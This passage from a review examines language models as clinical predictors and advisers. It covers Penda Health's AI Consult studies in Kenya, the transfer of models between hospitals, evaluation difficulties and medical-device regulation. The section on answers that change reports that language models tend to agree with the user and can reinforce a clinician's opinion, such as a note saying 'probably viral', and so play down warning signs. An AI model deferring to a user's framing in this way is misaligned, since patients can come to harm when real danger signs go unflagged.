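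*Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with tree-based models on the same tasks. The table gives the results for predicting dangerously high potassium and very low blood sugar an hour ahead.

| | Potassium: AUROC | Potassium: average PPV | Blood sugar: AUROC | Blood sugar: average PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
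| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Small sequence model trained on the records | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, a language model with no such training | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

No method was best throughout. The language model ranked patients about as well as the tree-based models on blood sugar and better on potassium, even though it had not been trained on any patients in the dataset. But its average PPV was the lowest on both tasks, so a larger share of its warnings would be false.

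The language model's predictions were also unstable. Keoliya and colleagues measured how much each model's risk estimate changed between moments up to ten minutes apart, and the language model's figure was more than 400 times that of any other method. If a patient's estimated risk went from 20% to 70% and back to 30% within ten minutes, without a new test result, an alarm set at 50% could go off and stop before a nurse reached the bed. A hospital could smooth the scores, but then warnings would come later when a patient deteriorates.

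Knowing medical rules is also different from applying them and from predicting a patient's future. In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) gave language models a worked example and the full rules of SAPS-II, a score that estimates the risk of death in intensive care. A 70-billion-parameter model calculated the total correctly in 32% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on examples of the calculation got it right every time.

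They found the same for Sepsis-3, which requires comparing a patient's organ function today with tomorrow's. The small trained model applied the rules almost perfectly when it had the measurements. But to give an early warning, it had to forecast tomorrow's blood pressure, urine output and laboratory results. The guideline doesn't explain how to do that, and every model did worse at it than at applying the rules.

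### Hospitals outside the training data

None of the results for Epic's models shows how well they would work at an unfamiliar hospital. Waxler and colleagues set aside a random tenth of patients for testing, and Nagarathnam and colleagues also divided their data by patient. The test patients therefore went to the same hospitals as the training patients. The data cover 310 health systems, so a new American hospital may well resemble one the model learned from. Epic has the data to check this by testing on health systems left out of training. Nagarathnam and colleagues call for tests in new settings and for local calibration before any routine use.

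Hospitals use different codes for the same thing, so general knowledge of language could make it easier to move a model between hospitals. A model that learned code 4711 for the clotting protein fibrinogen can't use another hospital's code 0815 until somebody matches the two, but a model that starts from the word "fibrinogen" doesn't need that matching. *PORTER* (2026) tested this by moving models from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto to MIMIC, the public database from one American hospital. The figures are AUROCs for predicting abnormal blood results in MIMIC.

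| | Moved, based on codes | Moved, based on descriptions (PORTER) | Trained on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fibrinogen | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| Low fibrinogen | 0.843 | 0.866 | 0.895 |
| Slow clotting (high INR) | 0.869 | 0.884 | 0.906 |
| High sodium | 0.812 | 0.818 | 0.836 |

Descriptions helped each time, but training on the new hospital's own records helped about as much again or more. At the Toronto hospital, the two moved models were about equally accurate, so the descriptions helped mainly with the move. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models* describes a similar pattern for records that a general language model had converted into numbers. This approach matched a specialised record model in that model's original setting and did modestly better in an outside group of patients whose codes the specialised model only partly covered, but it needed far more computing.

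*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) provides the cleanest test of general knowledge. It trained a language model on MIMIC records that described each event in ordinary words, then trained it again on the same records with bare codes in place of the words. The model's AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. It also did much worse when the descriptions were paired with the wrong events. The model's general knowledge therefore improved its predictions, but it was not enough by itself, because the version that used the original language model without adapting it to patient records did worst of all the training variants. The gain may be smaller for models that work with codes from the start, since such a model did as well as PORTER in Toronto.

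Narrow models can also work at hospitals outside their training data. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested predictions of death in intensive care at 115 outside hospitals. Gradient-boosted trees had a median AUROC of 0.817, and half of the hospitals fell between 0.772 and 0.853. A more elaborate model, which represents a patient's events as a network, scored 0.730 at first. After its designers changed how it handled each variable, it scored 0.824, slightly higher than the trees.

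Whether the hospital had recorded a patient's Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score for consciousness, mattered more. About a third of the intensive-care stays had no such score in the data from the first two days. The improved network model's AUROC was 0.852 for stays with the score and 0.775 for those without it, and the trees' AUROC fell by about as much. APACHE IVa, an older risk score that includes its own assessment of the patient's nervous system, was the most accurate of the three for patients without a recorded coma score, at 0.795. Those patients may also have differed in how ill they were and how closely staff monitored them, so the missing score may not explain the whole drop.

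## Where general language models fail as clinical advisers

COMPOSER-LLM used a language model for one small job inside a sepsis alarm. A clinician can also give the whole case to a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and get advice on any part of it. Such a model has no fixed list of inputs, so it won't miss a fact just because its designers left out a field. Much of the evidence on how this works with real patients comes from one chain of clinics in and around Nairobi.

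### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda began with a narrow tool, building decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda ran other quality programmes at the same time. But the trees covered few conditions, and officers still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and treating.

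AI Consult covers every visit. When the officer finishes typing in a field, such as the clinical notes or the diagnosis, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The prompt also contains a summary of Kenyan guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge, though she can still keep her decision.

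WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A simple rule based on age and heart rate might have prompted the same check, and the decisive evidence came from the officer's own examination.

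In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results after a one-month introduction. The error rates were calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

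| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The panel judged that about half of the treatment plans still contained an error with the tool, but its doctors often disagreed about which ones did. Two doctors independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their kappa on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. With error rates near one half, that kappa implies they agreed in roughly 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

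Random disagreement of this kind usually hides a difference between groups, so it probably didn't create this one. The raters' dependence on the written record is a bigger worry. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 450 to 490. An officer who did the same examination but wrote more down would look better to the panel. This could explain some of the gain in history-taking, though the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions. OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the raters.

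The tool did little at first. In the opening month, officers in both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, and treatment errors were only 4% lower in the group that could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, sent colleagues to coach the officers, and told each officer how they ranked. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in that group but stayed at 40% among officers who never saw the alerts. Visits were also longer in the group that saw the alerts, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

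Two deaths among the reported safety incidents illustrate how much depended on the response to the model's alerts. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer without the tool. The model had generated alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the officer. An infant with low oxygen died after seeing an officer who had the tool. It had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The model had enough information to generate the alerts in both cases, so missing context was not the problem.

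Patients reported no clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of good care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they got the drugs they wanted.

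### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a later version of the tool, using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, against firmer outcomes. Between April and July 2025 they randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

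Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although there were slightly more failures with the tool in the raw counts.

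The adjustment can reverse the direction of the effect because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If patients at Zimmerman did worse for other reasons, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. Adjusting is reasonable, but an effect that appears only after adjustment is weaker evidence than one visible in the raw counts.

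The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few tools have an effect that large, and the trial could easily miss a smaller one. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Six Kenyan family physicians judged the officers' notes to be better with the tool, with 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But the measures closer to actual care changed little. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. The trial also found no reliable differences in malaria prescribing, in diagnosing high blood pressure or in referring malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents, not including building and maintaining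 the software.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the panel about 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28%.

This differs from the usual problem with hospital alerts, which clinicians override mostly because they are irrelevant. Unlike a drug-interaction rule, a general model that reads the notes seems able to give relevant warnings across a wide range of illnesses, but it didn't make officers act on them. The trial offered no incentives for using the tool, whereas in the earlier study Penda had coached officers and praised those who used it well. This may partly explain why the trial found so little change in care.

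### Advice that fits the guideline but not the patient

In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) use the term "contextual error" for an answer that seems right given the medical record but is wrong because some context is missing or misunderstood. They give two causes. A model trained on data from one hospital, region or population may be used on different patients elsewhere, and a model trained on medical literature and exam questions learns little about the messier cases doctors see in practice.

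The usual remedies are to put local facts in the prompt, have the software search a database for relevant passages and add them, or train the model further on local examples. Li and colleagues argue that none of these can cover every combination of specialty, population and workflow. A search, for instance, helps only if the database holds material on patients like the one being treated. Li and colleagues propose, but don't test, models that adjust by themselves, for example by relying on laboratory values when a tissue slide is missing.

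Penda's experience suggests that prompting can give a model the institutional context it needs. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the first version of Penda's tool, used in 2024, and judged that its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them. A written summary of the rules was apparently enough, without any retraining.

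The same reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, or 7.8%. Only 14 records had guidance that departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 had guidance that followed the guidelines but was still unsafe for the patient. Officers carried 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations into their final notes. The tool's advice fully removed a risk from the officer's own notes in 118 records, so the balance was favourable, but by less than two to one. The model also made things up in 3.4% of records, mostly by expanding an abbreviation wrongly or confusing drug names.

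When Penda introduced the second version of its tool, the advice sometimes called for patient history that the clinics didn't routinely collect or tests they couldn't do. Korom and colleagues report that Penda corrected this by changing the prompt, though clinical officers still asked for the tool to include more local drugs and Kenyan guidance on meningitis and heart attacks.

Other errors occurred even though the decisive fact was already in the prompt, so a broader list of inputs can't fix them. One officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything, which is the reason to inject a drug instead of giving a tablet.

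Models may also recommend care that a patient can't afford. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Comparing costs doesn't show which diagnoses the physicians missed, so some of the extra tests may have been worthwhile. But patients paid cash for about 44% of the visits in Penda's first study, and these patients may go untreated if a sound plan is too expensive.

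Exam results are a poor guide to these problems. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* notes that models perform differently on African medical questions than on questions from the American licensing exam, and that few tests reflect care where resources are scarce. Even a good African exam would give the model cases that are already written up.

### When the model has to ask

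Three of the 12 safety incidents at Penda involved visits where the officer recorded too little or the patient left before care was complete. The model couldn't have helped with these. One could object that a language model, unlike a clinical score, can request missing information.

Penda set AI Consult to show a red alert whenever vital signs were missing, which in effect prompted officers to record them, and errors in history and examination fell by more than any other kind. But Penda's first prompt also produced red alerts for many other gaps in the history. The requests were reasonable, but answering them all would have changed too much about how officers worked, so Penda made the rule more lenient. MYCIN had the same problem with its long list of questions.

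Other models ask patients too few questions. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a test of six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT, that drafted replies to patients' messages using each patient's medical history. Clinicians usually ask questions, such as when the pain started and how bad it is, before they suggest a cause. The models left out key follow-up questions and tended to go straight to a diagnosis or a drug. Their replies were warmer than the doctors', so a patient could easily have found them more convincing.

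A system designed for taking histories does better. Google's AMIE questioned patients who had already booked an urgent appointment at a Boston hospital, then suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, reviewers watching the 98 conversations did not have to stop any of them for safety reasons. They noted one invented fact and clarified clinical points in five cases. With a sample this small, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot of patients in a national service. Doctors also saw every patient afterwards.

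The evidence doesn't show how often models in general ask for a missing fact that is decisive. Researchers could measure this by removing one such fact from each of several hundred real cases and counting how often the model asks for it before giving advice. They would also need to count unnecessary questions, because a model that asked about everything would score perfectly but be impractical to use.

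The problem is harder when patients use a model without a clinician. Suppose a man types that he has had a bad headache since breakfast. He leaves out that it reached its worst within a minute, because he doesn't know that this can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. If the risk of a bleed is 1% for someone with his message and the sudden onset multiplies the odds by 10, his risk is about 9%, and he should go to hospital at once. A model that doesn't ask about the onset, as a doctor would, may suggest a painkiller, which would be sensible advice for most people who send that message.

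In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji cites a randomised study of members of the public using language models and advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. He thinks clinicians are still better than the models in real situations at reaching a diagnosis from incomplete and disorganised information, which he considers a central clinical skill. He expects the models to improve.

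### Answers that change

A language model's answer can depend on exactly what it is asked, whereas a logistic score always gives the same result for the same inputs. COMPOSER-LLM's designers found this problem when they asked their language model directly about sepsis.

Wording can also carry the clinician's opinion. Li and colleagues warn that language models often agree with the user and can reinforce a doctor's biases. Suppose two officers see the same feverish child. One writes "fever for three days, neck a little stiff", and the other writes the same note with "probably viral" added. That phrase adds no new observation, but a model inclined to agree may give less weight to the stiff neck, a possible sign of meningitis. Like the blood culture orders in version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the phrase records what the clinician already thinks, but here it might prevent a warning.

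One of Penda's officers complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". Some changes are appropriate, because the software runs the model again after each new entry, and a test result should change the advice. The advice is faulty if it changes without a relevant new fact, or if it stays the same when there is one. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models don't revise their judgements dependably as the evidence about a patient changes. A narrow model's score can also be unstable, but a hospital can see the score change and find which input caused it.

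Clinicians can't be counted on to catch the errors either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help. The model cited passages that the physicians could check, but the researchers hadn't told them that some answers and citations were wrong. The physicians were more accurate with the model but sometimes accepted its wrong answers, much as the radiologists and hospital clinicians in earlier experiments followed biased software.

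### Why a general adviser is harder to test

A hospital can test a sepsis score by comparing its outputs with recorded outcomes. This doesn't work for a general adviser, which writes free text about any illness, so somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the usual method, in which experts write criteria and either people or another language model grades the answers against them. Evaluators can also split an answer into statements and check each against a reference text. This catches invented facts, but not the model's failure to ask a question it should have asked.

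Different graders can reach very different conclusions. Early in 2024, Penda's own quality team checked 100 outputs of the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe. A later review of that version found 7.8% of its outputs harmful. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful outputs about three times in 10,000. The model or its use may have changed between the reviews, but it seems more likely that the two groups had different ideas of harm.

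Language models can grade many more cases than doctors can. At Penda, GPT-4.1 and o3 agreed with the doctors slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other. But GPT-4.1's grades showed a larger benefit from AI Consult, with 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer by the doctors' grades. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because officers with AI Consult had already revised their notes to fit a language model's feedback.

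A general adviser also lacks a single threshold that staff can raise or lower. AI Consult has three colours, and the table shows how often the doctors found an error in each category, by final colour. The table includes officers who never saw the colours.

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
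| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours are informative for diagnosis and treatment but not for tests, and a third of the treatment plans marked green still contained an error. A hospital can reduce false alarms from a sepsis score by raising the cut-off, but Penda had to rewrite the instructions and examples in the prompt. A new example meant to reduce alerts about history might also change the advice on treatment, so the only safe course is to retest the whole tool.

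The model also changes. Penda used GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 and o3 by the time Korom and colleagues published. Agweyu and colleagues describe their trial as a benchmark for its time, because the results apply to one version of one model. According to WEMU, a trial able to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes would need about 139,000 people. At the first trial's pace of about 800 patients a week, enrolling them would take more than three years, and the model would probably be out of date before the results came in.

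OpenAI and Penda are more optimistic. Korom and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is now putting models to proper use rather than improving them, and OpenAI argues the same in its account of the study. The change after Penda began coaching its officers supports this view. But the tests of medical knowledge on which newer models score better don't measure whether a model questions a sparse patient history or considers what the officer has already written. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that language models are not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support.

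Images raise the same difficulty. A specialist classifier for diabetic retinopathy answers one question about one kind of photograph, so researchers can measure its sensitivity and specificity. A general model that accepts images may receive photographs of rashes, chest X-rays and brain scans. It may also rely on shortcuts, as narrower models did. A fair comparison would give the general model, a specialist classifier and radiologists the same images and report each finding separately.

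### What the law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from review by the Food and Drug Administration. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. A text adviser for doctors can meet these conditions if it shows its reasons, but a model that interprets X-rays or advises patients directly can't.

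The last condition assumes that clinicians who can check the basis will do so. The experiment with the 46 physicians is evidence against relying on that assumption, since they had the cited passages in front of them.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software whose maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment. An outside body must assess most such software before sale. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on the maker's stated purpose, so a chatbot sold for general use can stay outside the device rules even if doctors consult it every day.

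Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its authority. The trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial.
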